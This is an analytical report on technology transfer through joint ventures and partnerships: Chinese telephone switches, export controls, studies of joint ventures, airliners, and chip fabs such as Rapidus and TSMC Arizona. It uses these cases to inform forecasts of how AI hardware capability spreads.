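The lag from joint venture to own design was eight years, compared with six for the train makers and 22 for SAIC, the Shanghai carmaker. Most of those eight years passed before PTIC commissioned a switch. The design took only two or three years from the 1989 contract, so a forecaster who watched only the venture would have had little warning.

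The market shares are less precise than they look. Liu and Dalum give Great Dragon 14 percent of the market in 1998, and China Economic Review gives Huawei 30 percent that year. Their combined 44 percent exceeds the figure for all domestic companies two years later, so the sources probably used different measures.

Chinese companies also caught up in a product that had lost some of its importance. Smith-Gillespie (2001), in *Building China's High-Tech Telecom Equipment Industry*, notes that people in China regarded digital switches as the most advanced telecommunications technology in 1992. By 2001 the industry had moved on to mobile, optical and internet equipment, and foreign companies dominated the advanced end of the Chinese market. By 2006 Huawei was the world's largest seller of traditional digital switches, with 16 percent of the market.

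### How much did Shanghai Bell contribute?

In the best-known account of the industry, *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catching-up*, Mu and Lee (2005) give the joint venture Shanghai Bell a central role, finding that know-how spread from it to the group behind the HJD-04 and to Huawei. In their view, the Chinese government made this possible by trading market access for technology, and then helped by promoting domestic makers.

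The dates fit the first part of this account. By 1997 seven ventures were making foreign switches in China, with partners from Belgium, Germany, Sweden, Japan, the United States and Canada. Six of the seven started production in 1992 or later, after Wu's team had finished, so if the team learned anything from a joint venture's factory, it was from Shanghai Bell's. The link to Huawei is harder to establish. By 1995 its engineers could have learned from several ventures, from the HJD-04 or from imported switches, and we can't tell from the order of events which of these mattered.

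Wu's history suggests that a joint venture was not strictly necessary. He knew the F-150 long before Fujitsu's Chinese venture began production in 1995, so engineers could learn a lot about its design by working with an imported switch. In a survey from the late 1990s that Liu and Dalum cite, Chinese companies named foreign firms' product information, exhibitions and specialist journals among their most important sources of technology, though a company may prefer not to tell a surveyor that it learned from a rival's former staff. The laser builders whom Collins studied could not have managed with such sources alone, but a Chinese engineer could read about a switch and then examine a working one.

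Mu and Lee also stress that the market was divided. The foreign ventures sold to big cities, where customers could pay high prices, and took little interest in counties, towns and villages. The HJD-04 was a small, cheap system for those places, and ZTE and Huawei started there too. Rural orders gave the Chinese companies income and practice for several years before they had to compete with Shanghai Bell in the cities. In Beijing, local companies still had only 4.4 percent of the market in 1995.

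Liu and Dalum's explanation starts from this mismatch between foreign products and local needs. Foreign companies had designed their switches for rich countries. Had the switches suited Chinese customers better, newcomers would have had less room. Chinese companies also noticed problems that the ventures overlooked. China had bought nearly every major model of switch in the world, so it needed equipment to make them work together, and Huawei and ZTE were early to develop it. In mobile phones, by contrast, foreign handsets suited Chinese buyers well, and foreign brands dominated for longer.

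The two explanations are compatible, since know-how from the ventures helps explain why Chinese engineers could build a switch and the neglected rural market explains why customers bought it. The neglected market matters for a forecast because export controls can also leave Chinese buyers underserved. A Chinese company that can't buy the best foreign chip may accept a domestic chip it would otherwise have ignored.

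Mu and Lee also argue that digital switches were easier to catch up in because their technology developed along a predictable path. If engineers know roughly what the next product will look like, a follower can aim its research at it. The idea comes from work on South Korea, which caught up in cars and memory chips but did less well in personal computers and home appliances, where change was harder to foresee. Liu and Dalum object that the pattern was reversed in China, where by 2008 computer and consumer electronics makers had done well while car and memory-chip makers lagged. This is a serious problem for forecasting the spread of AI hardware from predictability alone, particularly since memory chips are one of the exceptions.

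Smith-Gillespie gives the joint ventures much less credit. After interviews in China in January 2001, he concluded that Huawei and ZTE had succeeded largely through their own research and by buying good components from specialist suppliers around the world. Communications equipment is made of parts that can be combined in many ways, so a company can buy some and design the rest. China Economic Review reports that Huawei put 40 percent of its staff into research, and describes a chip Huawei developed for its own products in 1992 as the company's big break.

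These interviews took place a decade after the HJD-04, and many of the products they covered were internet routers and optical systems. By then Huawei had its own laboratories and needed the ventures less. Its managers also liked to describe its technology as independent. So what Smith-Gillespie gathered is good evidence of how the companies stayed close to the leaders after 1995, but it can't settle how they got started.

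Spending on research helps explain which Chinese company won. Great Dragon had the HJD-04, state backing and a reputation as a national hero, but it was badly managed and invested too little in its next products. It also had an intellectual property dispute with the army institute. Liu and Dalum blame state ownership and contrast Great Dragon with Huawei and ZTE, which they describe as private. But Smith-Gillespie classes ZTE as state-owned, and if he is right, ownership explains less than research spending does.

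### The chips inside System 12

Shanghai Bell is also the closest precedent for a partnership that governments allowed even though it involved a component they restricted. System 12 relied on chips that ITT had designed for it. *VLSI Technology* (1984), an issue of ITT's technical journal *Electrical Communication*, is entirely about chips with very many transistors and opens with an article on custom designs. A factory that could assemble the switch but not make its chips would have to keep buying them from abroad. The Chinese government required Shanghai Bell to manufacture large-scale integrated circuits in China.

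Exports of advanced chip technology to China needed the consent of COCOM, the committee through which the Western allies and Japan coordinated their Cold War export controls. Any member could veto another's sale, as the U.S. House Select Committee explains, so the United States could block a Belgian company's exports to Shanghai.

Export controls loosened while the venture was getting started. The United States amended its rules on exports to China in 1983 (Lee, 1985, *1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations*). By 1986 COCOM had agreed on a "green zone" of equipment that China could get with faster approval. More sophisticated technology still needed case-by-case review, and the Office of Technology Assessment complained that there were no clear guidelines on what to prohibit.

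These reviews could take years. In January 1987, 536 American licence applications for exports to China, worth $730 million, were past the legal time limit. About 90 percent had been waiting for more than 120 days, and the 20 oldest for between 700 and 1,169 days. The applications covered all kinds of goods, so they indicate how long a sensitive component could be delayed, but not how long the System 12 chips were.

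In 1988 Shanghai Bell and a city bureau founded Shanghai Belling, which the electronics distributor LCSC describes as China's first joint venture in integrated circuits with foreign participation. That was five years after the System 12 agreement and two years after Shanghai Bell started making switches. Controls can't have delayed the chip company's founding by more than five years, and probably delayed it by much less, because a chip plant takes time to plan and China was very short of foreign currency in 1986. Belling would also have needed time after 1988 to produce usable chips.

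Whatever the delay was, it did not stop Shanghai Bell from making switches, presumably with imported chips, or Wu's team from developing the HJD-04. *Technology transfer and the acquisition of technological capabilities*, Shen's thesis on the two switches, explains that the Chinese design combined selected imported components with local expertise. Wu's team was not copying ITT's switch, so it could design around ITT's restricted chips instead of reproducing them.

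*Digital SPC Switching Technology* (Fischman and Jorstad, 1990), a study for the Pentagon, concluded that controlling the switches themselves might not be feasible because so many countries already had the technology. Suppliers nearly always had to agree to transfer technology to win a foreign order. Even without a local factory, a sale came with documents and maintenance that revealed a lot about the technology. Suppliers normally refused to hand over their source code, but engineers in Taiwan had reverse engineered it. Some limits remained. For example, Alcatel's proposed venture in the Soviet Union would have made a System 12 switch without two of its more advanced features.

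COCOM dissolved in March 1994, about two years after the HJD-04 went on sale. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996) describes how a joint venture in China then obtained advanced broadband equipment. The venture was between an American partnership and a Chinese partner owned mainly by a military agency.

Making up for ordinary chips through clever design would be much harder in an AI accelerator than in a telephone switch. A telephone call needs little computing, so a clever arrangement of modules could be enough in a switch, but the logic chip and its memory determine most of an accelerator's performance. Governments were also relaxing their controls on China in the 1980s, while today they are adding to them. The System 12 case is a reason to ask what a recipient could build without the restricted part, but it is a poor guide to how many years a restriction on AI chips would delay that recipient.

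### Similar openings in Brazil, India and Korea

Other developing countries also let foreign companies make switches locally and then tried to design their own. Brazil, India and South Korea all succeeded before China did. Fischman and Jorstad list each of the three as having its own digital switch in serial production in 1990.

| Country | Foreign switches in local production, 1990 | Own design in production, 1990 | What followed |
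|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Ericsson's AXE | Tropico | No leading exporter |
| India | Alcatel's E10 | C-DOT's switches | No leading exporter |
| South Korea | System 12 and AT&T's switches | TDX | Samsung and LG became strong in mobile technology |
| China | System 12 | None | Huawei became a world leader |

Fischman and Jorstad put South Korea in the middle of their three levels of ability, and Brazil, India and China at the bottom. They credited Brazil and India, but not China, with some innovative technology. Wu's team completed the HJD-04 switch eleven months later. Fischman and Jorstad had judged China by the products it already had, so they missed one that was two-thirds finished. Unlike the executives who underestimated China's train makers, they had no contract to defend.

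The country that was last to design its own switch went furthest, so the date of the first domestic design is little help in predicting when, or whether, a country will reach parity. Fischman and Jorstad also found no evidence of a formal technology transfer behind the Brazilian, Indian or Korean designs, which weakens the case that a joint venture was essential. However, foreign companies were making switches in all three countries.

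Market size can't explain the pattern either, since India's potential market was enormous and South Korea's was fairly small. The difference may depend more on which companies did the learning. In South Korea, Samsung made both System 12 and the Korean TDX, and Goldstar (later LG) made both AT&T's switches and the TDX, so each company could use what it learned from foreign and domestic designs in its next products. In India, one organisation designed the domestic switch while another, Indian Telephone Industries, made Alcatel's under licence. China began with a similar separation, but Huawei and ZTE soon did their own research and manufacturing. This explanation is plausible, but four countries are too few to really test it.

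### From switches to mobile networks

Chinese companies started making later generations of equipment sooner. The dates in the table are from a 2004 Chinese study cited by Liu and Dalum. GSM was the European standard for digital mobile phones, and GPRS added data to it.

| Product | Arrives in China | Chinese companies start making it | Lag | Gap with foreign products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital switches | 1982 | 1992 | 10 years | None |
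| GSM | 1994 | 1999 | 5 years | Large |
| GPRS | 2000 | 2000 | None | Limited |

The falling lag fits the idea that absorptive capacity builds up over time. GPRS is a favorable example, though, because a company that could already make GSM equipment had much of what it needed. The GSM row also shows that the date of a first product can be misleading. Chinese companies were making GSM equipment five years after the standard arrived, but their equipment was still far behind.

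The GSM market was harder to enter than the switch market had been because foreign companies held the patents and Chinese operators had already committed to those companies' systems. Huawei and ZTE spent heavily on CDMA, a rival American standard, and the Chinese government pressed Qualcomm, which owned the technology, to license it to Chinese firms. When the operator China Unicom began buying CDMA equipment in 2001, Motorola won the largest share and ZTE only a small one.

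Huawei went abroad, looking first for customers who wanted low prices. It set up joint laboratories with Texas Instruments and Motorola, and it gained engineers who had trained elsewhere. A former chief technology officer of Beijing Capital Telecommunication, whose parent company had a venture with Nokia, told Liu and Dalum that many of its engineers had left for Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies. As in the car industry, a foreign firm's partner could end up training staff for other companies. By 2005 Huawei was making about 60 percent of its sales outside China, and by 2008 it was the world's fourth-largest supplier of complete networks for the European third-generation standard.

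American export controls later cut Huawei off from the chips it needed for 5G phones and from the software and machines for making such chips. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes Huawei's return to the 5G phone market in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. Huawei now leads Chinese AI chip design.

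## How typical are these cases, and where did partnerships teach little?

Most Chinese parent companies learned something from their joint ventures, but much less than Sifang learned from its train contracts. Trains, cars and telephone switches are famous cases partly because Chinese companies now compete in all three with the foreign companies that taught them, so a forecaster who starts from these cases will probably expect too much. Suppose 20 companies learn from foreign partners, and only five of them ever sell a product of their own design, all within ten years. Someone who has heard only of those five will expect a new partnership to succeed within ten years, when the chance is one in four.

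The remedy is to study partnerships regardless of how they turned out, as two teams of economists have done for Chinese manufacturing as a whole.

### The average joint venture

Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, combined a government list of all international joint ventures in China with company accounts and patent applications from 1998 to 2007. Of the 3,190 ventures in their sample in 2002, 438 made textiles or clothing and 272 made communications, computer or electronic equipment, so the average is not specific to electronics.

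Foreign companies tended to choose partners that were already large, productive and innovative, so simply comparing those partners with other firms would overstate the ventures' effect. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared changes in each Chinese parent after its venture began with changes in other Chinese firms over the same years. The parents' productivity rose 7.3 percent more, and their patent applications about 6 percent more. A newer statistical method, which allows the effect to vary between firms and years, gave estimates of 15 percent for productivity and about 5 percent for patents.

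Private firms gained more than state-owned ones. The estimates, though imprecise, imply no gain and possibly a loss for a parent wholly owned by the state. This fits Howell's finding that ventures weakened the incentive of China's state-owned carmakers to upgrade. Jiang and colleagues also report larger gains from American, British and German partners. This result is less reliable because they checked 27 places of origin and listed only those with statistically significant effects, a few of which will appear by chance in that many checks.

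The main sample leaves out firms with fewer than five years of data, so it misses firms that failed quickly. When Jiang and colleagues relaxed this rule, the productivity gain fell from 7.3 to 5.7 percent. The drop is small, but we would expect a drop if the firms that failed quickly had learned less.

Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*, studied 176 Chinese firms that formed their first joint venture between 1998 and 2013. They matched each with up to four similar firms that never formed one. Four years later, sales at the firms with joint ventures were 27 percent higher than expected from the comparison.

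Sales can rise because of a foreign brand or extra capital, so Choi and colleagues also looked for signs of learning in patents. They counted each company's patents in each technical field and scored how similar the Chinese firm's mix was to its foreign partner's, from 0 for no fields in common to 1 for the same mix. They kept the foreign partner's mix fixed as of the year the venture began, so the score could rise only if the Chinese firm moved towards its partner. The score rose, which is better evidence of learning than a rise in sales, although two companies can patent in the same field with very different levels of skill.

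Neither study found a change close to the train makers' transformation. In 1999, according to the data Choi and colleagues use, a Chinese manufacturing worker produced 8.4 percent as much value as an American one. If a venture made that worker 15 percent more productive, the figure would rise to about 9.7 percent. By 2020, the actual figure for Chinese manufacturing was 38 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure productivity differently, but one venture clearly closed only a small part of the gap.

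### What reached other companies

Jiang and colleagues also found gains at Chinese firms that had no venture. Before China joined the WTO, a one-percentage-point increase in the ventures' share of an industry's sales was associated with about 0.9 percent higher productivity at other firms in the industry. After China joined, the figure was about 1.5 percent. They roughly calculate that this spillover accounts for about 5 percent of the growth in average productivity from 1998 to 2007.

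The spillover grew just as China was dropping many of its rules requiring joint ventures. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WTO membership made foreign companies more willing to bring their best technology because they trusted China's future policies more. Much else changed in China around 2002, but the result held when the researchers controlled for tariff cuts, privatisation and looser investment rules in particular industries. If their explanation is right, a recipient can learn more from partners who trust its policies than from partners it forces to share technology.

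The next table compares the main estimates. "Exposure" is the growth in sales of foreign-owned and jointly owned firms in a Chinese industry, as a share of the industry's sales in 1998.

| Who changed | Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese parents | Productivity | 7 to 15% higher | Jiang and colleagues |
| Chinese parents | Sales after four years | 27% higher | Choi and colleagues |
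| Other Chinese firms in the industry | Productivity, per point of the ventures' sales share | 0.9% higher, later 1.5% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Other Chinese firms in the industry | Sales growth, per point of exposure | 0.09 points higher | Choi and colleagues |
| American firms in the industry | Sales growth, per point of exposure | 0.11 points lower | Choi and colleagues |

Both studies leave out some kinds of partnership. The Jamestown Foundation's *Contract Manufacturing and Technology Transfer Risks* points out that almost nobody has studied how technology spreads through contract manufacturers. Its main example is Luxshare, a Chinese electronics maker founded by a former worker at the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn. Foxconn supplied half of Luxshare's revenue from 2007 to 2010, and Luxshare has since taken over some of Foxconn's work for Apple. But Luxshare is a success that people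 remember, so we can't use it to estimate how often contract manufacturing produces a rival.

### Did half of China's technology come from abroad?

*Quid Pro Quo* (Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott, 2015) models the effects of China's market-for-technology policy on the world economy. Its estimate, summarised in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015), is much larger. By 2010, more than half of all the technology that Chinese firms owned was estimated to have come from foreign firms.

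The model treats technology as a stock of designs, inventions and products that a company has the right to use. When SAIC owns a share of the rights to make a General Motors car in China, that share counts as SAIC's technology, even if its engineers couldn't design the next model. The estimate is therefore closer to a measure of licensed production than of the ability to design cars, which is why it seems to contradict the 5 percent from Jiang and colleagues and the 8.3 percent that Bai and colleagues found for cars.

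It is also an inference, since nobody counted the designs. Holmes and colleagues used the amount of foreign investment in China to infer how much technology foreign firms must have handed over to get access. They did check one assumption against patents. When a Chinese firm and a foreign partner jointly owned a Chinese patent, the Chinese firm's name almost never appeared on a matching patent abroad. Foreign companies were apparently willing to share because they expected to keep their partners out of other markets, much as Kawasaki did with its trains.

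### The losses that no one at the table counts

Choi and colleagues argue that companies agree to ventures that may create a rival because each company weighs the damage to itself but ignores the damage to other companies in its own country. Choi and Shin (2025), in *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?*, quote a remark about American companies in China: "They don't care if all their US competitors lose." Suppose a large American toolmaker would earn $10 million from a Chinese venture and later lose $6 million as its partner becomes a competitor. It signs because it gains $4 million overall. A smaller American toolmaker with no part in the deal loses $7 million to the same competitor. Together the two American companies are $3 million worse off, but nobody in the negotiation had a reason to count the smaller company's loss.

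The evidence for these losses comes from 1,017 publicly listed American companies. Between 1999 and 2012, those in industries with more foreign investment in China had slower growth in sales, employment, capital and research spending. The estimated effect on their patents was too small to distinguish from zero.

American firms might have struggled in these industries anyway, if China was becoming strong in them for other reasons and foreign investors followed. Choi and colleagues addressed this by using Korean and Japanese investment in India to identify industries moving abroad for reasons unconnected with the United States or China, and the estimated losses became larger. This helps, but an industry moving to Asia in general could have hurt American firms even without joint ventures in China.

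Choi and colleagues then built a model in which each industry has a large and a small American firm and a similar pair in China. In the model, a joint venture between the two large firms raises the yearly rate at which technology passes to the Chinese one from 2.4 to 15.4 percent, which cuts the average wait for a transfer from about 42 years to six and a half. They chose these rates to make the model match the growth they had observed in the data, so the waits are not measured diffusion lags.

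They used the model to estimate what would have happened if the United States had banned new ventures. The table gives each result as a permanent percentage change in consumption.

| Ban on new ventures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All industries, from 1999 | +1.2% | −10.3% |
| Only where the American leader is far ahead, from 1999 | +1.3% | −10.3% |
| All industries, from 1999, if large American firms already had to compensate small ones | −0.6% | −2.0% |
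| All industries, from 2025 | −0.7% | −2.5% |

The ban from 1999 cuts the large American firms' profits by 22 percent, but it raises the small firms' profits by about 5 percent and real wages by 3 percent. Americans consume less at first and take about 20 years to become better off than they would have been without the ban. When the large firms have to pay for the harm they do to the small ones, they form fewer ventures, and a ban no longer helps. This supports the argument that the main problem is the harm the large firms ignore.

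By 2025 the average gap between American and Chinese firms had narrowed so much that a ban would prevent little further learning, while American firms would still lose the profits from their ventures. That result is for manufacturing as a whole and may not apply to advanced chips. In the model, "far ahead" means the American leader is about twice as productive as its Chinese rival, but in EUV lithography no Chinese company has a working product to sell.

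The model has only two countries, but China could turn to a Japanese company if an American one refused, as the railways ministry turned to Kawasaki after Hitachi said no. Choi and colleagues note that a ban could also slow Japanese deals, because a Japanese firm that no longer fears being beaten by an American rival has less reason to hurry. They also assume that China's government would not respond to a ban by spending more on research. Each of these assumptions could change the estimate of how much time a ban would gain.

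### How soon do rivals find out?

Companies learn about each other's work quickly even without a partnership. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield found, using data from 100 American firms, that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

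American companies gave their newest technology to foreign businesses they controlled. Mansfield and Romeo (1980), in *Technology Transfer to Overseas Subsidiaries by U.S.-Based Firms*, found that the technology was on average about 6 years old when it was transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries, 10 years old for subsidiaries in developing countries, and 13 years old for licences and joint ventures. Volkswagen's early ventures in China, which assembled outdated models, fit this pattern.

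The data on these ages come from the 1960s and 1970s, and a strong buyer can get newer technology, as China's railways ministry did. But such gaps matter a lot for products that change quickly. If a new generation of chips arrives every two to three years, a recipient of 13-year-old technology starts four to six generations behind, and it still needs time to learn the technology.

Mansfield's one year measures how fast information travels, but a company that has the information may still be unable to run the process. For example, a chipmaker that discovers a rival has switched to a new metal for its wiring can avoid testing many other metals. It still has to buy suitable machines, find a supplier whose metal is pure enough, and adjust temperatures and timings until the yield is high enough to make money. The rival's settings might not work on the chipmaker's machines.

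Citations suggest a longer lag when companies build on each other's work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how fast research spreads by the most common delay before one firm cites another's, which was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation doesn't prove that the second firm could make the first one's product, so even 4.8 years is probably too low an estimate for a complicated manufacturing process.

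### Forty years of building airliners

China's experience with commercial aircraft shows that a country can know how to build an airliner and still fail to bring one into service. Chinese engineers had already built one, the Y-10, before their main foreign partner arrived. It first flew in Shanghai in 1980, looked much like a Boeing 707 and used American engines. The government abandoned it a few years later, and it never entered airline service.

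In 1985 the American company McDonnell Douglas agreed to have its MD-82, a jet with about 150 seats, assembled in Shanghai. The factory delivered its first aircraft in 1987 and completed 35 by the mid-1990s. Five of them went to an American airline, so Shanghai's workers had learned to assemble an aircraft to international standards. But they worked mostly from imported kits, and McDonnell Douglas kept the design work in the United States.

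A second agreement, in 1992, was more ambitious. Chinese factories were to make most of the airframe for 40 aircraft, later reduced to 20. Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and decided to stop making the MD-90, the model China was learning to build. Only two of the Chinese MD-90s flew. A plan to develop a 100-seat jet with Airbus collapsed in 1998, which left Shanghai without an airliner to work on.

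China started again in 2002 with the ARJ21, a regional jet whose fuselage closely resembles the MD-90's. It entered service in 2016, years late. The state-owned company COMAC, founded in 2008, developed the larger C919 to compete with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. The C919 first flew in 2017 and carried its first paying passengers in 2023.

| Milestone | Event | Date | Lag from 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
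| Licensed production | Shanghai delivers its first MD-82 | 1987 | 2 years |
| Own design, regional jet | ARJ21 enters service | 2016 | 31 years |
| Own design, larger jet | C919 enters service | 2023 | 38 years |
| Own engine in airline service | Chinese engine still in testing | 2025 | More than 40 years |
| Parity | Not reached | – | More than 40 years |

The aircraft factory reached licensed production as quickly as the train makers did, so a forecaster looking at both industries after three years could not have told them apart. The later lags overstate how long learning takes, because they include many years when nobody was teaching and there was little to build. The C919 took 15 years from COMAC's founding. It is still rare, with about a dozen delivered in 2024, compared with about 600 of Airbus's A320 family.

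COMAC designed the C919, China's best-known airliner, but buys many of its most difficult systems from foreign companies or their joint ventures. Prescott mentions one of these ventures, in which General Electric (GE) transferred jet navigation technology to a Chinese partner. The engine, the LEAP-1C, comes from CFM, a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran, and its export to COMAC requires US licences. The US government suspended those licences in May 2025 and restored them in July.

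When GE and its French partner were forming CFM in the early 1970s, the US government worried that the French would learn from the core of GE's engine, which GE had developed for a bomber. It approved the partnership on condition that GE build the core in the United States and ship it to France complete. The two companies could therefore sell an engine together without the French partner learning to make its most sensitive part.

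The core is so sensitive because its turbine blades have to withstand gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because air flows through tiny channels inside them. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal so that it has no internal boundaries where it could slowly pull apart. A rival can buy an engine, cut open a blade and measure the channels, but won't learn from this how the maker cast thousands of blades with hardly any defects.

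China's own engine for the C919 is the CJ-1000A, from the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China. Engineers assembled the first complete one in 2017 and were testing it on a military transport aircraft by 2023, and it was still in testing in 2025. China has basic skill in the field, since it makes engines for its newest fighters. But airline engines have different requirements, because they must burn little fuel and run for many thousands of hours between major repairs.

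### Why did aircraft take so much longer than trains?

The biggest difference was continuity of production. The railways ministry's orders kept its train makers in constant practice, while Shanghai built 35 aircraft in about eight years and then almost none for more than a decade, long enough for skills to fade.

China also had less bargaining power with aircraft and engine makers than with the four competing train makers. Only a few companies can make a modern airliner engine, and none was willing to teach China how to make the core. McDonnell Douglas was the weakest of the big aircraft makers, which may explain why it agreed to share as much as it did. Its weakness is also why it disappeared before China had learned much from the second agreement.

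Safety rules also slowed progress in aircraft. China's railways ministry both bought the trains and decided whether they were fit to run, but an airliner that flies abroad must satisfy foreign regulators, who want years of evidence. Aircraft are also harder to improve in service. The ministry could run a faulty train at a lower speed while engineers fixed it, but an airline has few such options with an engine that might fail over the sea.

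Picking aircraft because they were slow is as biased as picking trains because they were fast, so we can't use the aircraft case to estimate how often partnerships fail. It is more useful as a warning about features that can slow learning. AI chips are more like trains, because they need no foreign safety certificate and a buyer can use a mediocre one straight away. EUV lithography is more like the jet engine, since it has a single seller and is subject to export controls.

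## What have chip partnerships passed on, and what happened when they were cut off?

Chip partnerships have usually led to a first working product within two to three years, about as fast as the train and aircraft contracts did. Making that product in volume and at a profit takes longer, even when the owner of the technology wants the recipient to succeed. Chinese companies got useful starting points from these partnerships, but they also hired foreign-trained engineers, bought machines and did their own research. When the help stopped, the companies that already had working factories or designs kept improving, while one that was still setting up its factory stalled.

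### A willing teacher: IBM and Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make leading-edge chips in Japan. That December, IBM and Rapidus (2022) announced that they would jointly develop IBM's 2 nm technology for mass production. IBM had built a 2 nm prototype in 2021. The US and Japanese governments both supported the project, so it gives some idea of how fast a transfer can go when nobody is trying to stop it.

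Rapidus had a lot to learn. Inquirer's *IBM partners with new Japanese chip maker, Rapidus, to make advanced chips* notes that Japan's most advanced plant at the time made 40 nm chips, many generations behind. An IBM executive replied that Japan was not starting from scratch, because its companies lead the world in chip materials and equipment. Rapidus sent about 100 engineers to IBM's laboratory in Albany, New York. DIGITIMES reports that it looked for people who had developed chips at big Japanese companies between the 1990s and the early 2000s, so their experience was with much older processes.

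| Step | Date | Years since the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Construction starts in Hokkaido | September 2023 | 0.7 |
| First use of an EUV machine | April 2025 | 2.3 |
| Working prototype transistors | July 2025 | 2.6 |
| Volume production of standard chips (planned) | October 2027 to March 2028 | 4.8 to 5.3 |
| Full-scale production of AI chips (planned) | April 2028 or later | 5.3 or more |

The early steps went quickly. According to a Rapidus announcement carried by Design & Reuse, the company used its EUV machine about three months after delivery and had connected more than 200 machines by June 2025. A company can buy this kind of progress because the machines' makers already know how to install them.

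But making a working transistor is much easier than making a working chip. Processors keep the data they use most in SRAM, a fast memory made on the same silicon as the logic. Each bit of SRAM usually needs a cell of six closely matched transistors, so a 256-megabit test array has about 1.6 billion transistors. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, reports that Rapidus could make the transistors but was having much more trouble combining them into memory cells.

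In December, Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Rapidus would delay full-scale production of chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later. The company had planned to start making them at the same time as its simpler chips for products such as cars and robots. A company executive blamed the delay on growing customer demands. Faisal adds that Rapidus had missed a milestone for working SRAM in the summer and that its yields were improving slowly. A spokesperson told EconoTimes that the company was still aiming to start production by March 2028 (*Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

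Rapidus has not published a yield. The Japanese economy ministry (METI) outlines the company's plan in *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, which lists better transistors and higher yield as the main remaining tasks. The plan is to achieve them with more trial runs and less dust in the clean room. The ministry left out the details to protect Rapidus from competitors. Orders are also a concern. In July, the company had about 60 potential customers but no committed buyer of large volumes, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

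IBM could not teach Rapidus everything it needed to know. *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*, from heise online, notes that IBM no longer operates any chip plants. Its researchers knew how to make a 2 nm transistor in a laboratory but had never mass-produced 2 nm chips.

TSMC, the most experienced manufacturer, is slow too. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the factories and increasing production now takes five to seven years. His example was A14, the generation after 2 nm, which is due in volume in 2028. Nearly 90 percent of TSMC's 256-megabit SRAM test arrays already worked on A14 in July 2026. Rapidus plans to start selling 2 nm chips at about the same time as TSMC starts selling A14, and from a weaker position in testing.

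### TSMC teaches its own plant

TSMC's first factory in Arizona is an even easier case, because the transfer was within one company. TSMC had no reason to hold anything back, and it could send experienced staff from Taiwan, where it had used the plant's 4 nm process since 2022.

TSMC announced the project in 2020 and planned to reach full production in 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment and moved the date to 2025. The plant started high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, more than four years after the announcement. TSMC describes this in its annual report as earlier than scheduled, which is true of the revised 2025 date.

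Once its machines were running, TSMC's Arizona plant almost immediately caught up with comparable Taiwanese plants on yield. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business said its early yield was about 4 percentage points higher than theirs, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s First Plant in Arizona Achieves Early Chip Production Yields* (2024). The annual report describes the yields only as comparable. Borecraft's blog post *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) gives a yield of about 92 percent but cites no source.

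TSMC is preparing its second Arizona factory for 3 nm chips. Workers finished the building in 2025, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected the first machines to arrive in the last quarter of 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the target for volume production. That would be almost five years after TSMC started making 3 nm chips in Taiwan, mostly because of decisions about where and when to invest. TSMC first aimed for 2026, then 2028, and then brought the date forward to 2027 because, Focus Taiwan reports, American customers wanted the chips sooner.

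The comparison with Rapidus suggests that a forecaster should check whether the company sharing a process has already used it in volume production. TSMC had mostly solved the problems in the process it gave Arizona, while IBM had not yet faced the production problems of the one it gave Rapidus. The plants also differ in their staff, customers and age of technology, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the company that shared the process.

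### Why a chip factory needs so much practice

Each step in a fab has a recipe that specifies settings such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and time. Two machines of the same model can give slightly different results with the same recipe, so engineers adjust each one. A mistake in one step may go unnoticed until a test dozens of steps later. Intel's engineers could not always tell which differences between factories were harmless, so the company copied its successful factories in every detail that might matter, under a policy called Copy Exactly.

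Learning from finished chips is slow because a wafer can take around three months to pass through an advanced fab. A team that has to see the result of one change before trying the next gets about four attempts a year. Big manufacturers run many experiments at once, which a newcomer with few orders can't afford. Rapidus wants to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which METI expects to shorten each round of testing and improvement.

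A simple formula shows why high yield is especially hard to reach for AI chips. If faults fall on a wafer at random, and one fault ruins a chip, then

Y = e^(−A × D)

- Y is the yield.
- A is the area of the chip in square centimetres.
- D is the average number of serious faults per square centimetre.
- e is about 2.718.

| Faults per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
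|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A factory that makes phone chips profitably may therefore lose money on AI chips made with the same process. Designers reduce the problem by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, so real yields are usually higher than the formula gives. Because yield depends on chip size, a reported yield is of little use without it, which is another reason not to rely on the 92 percent figure for Arizona.

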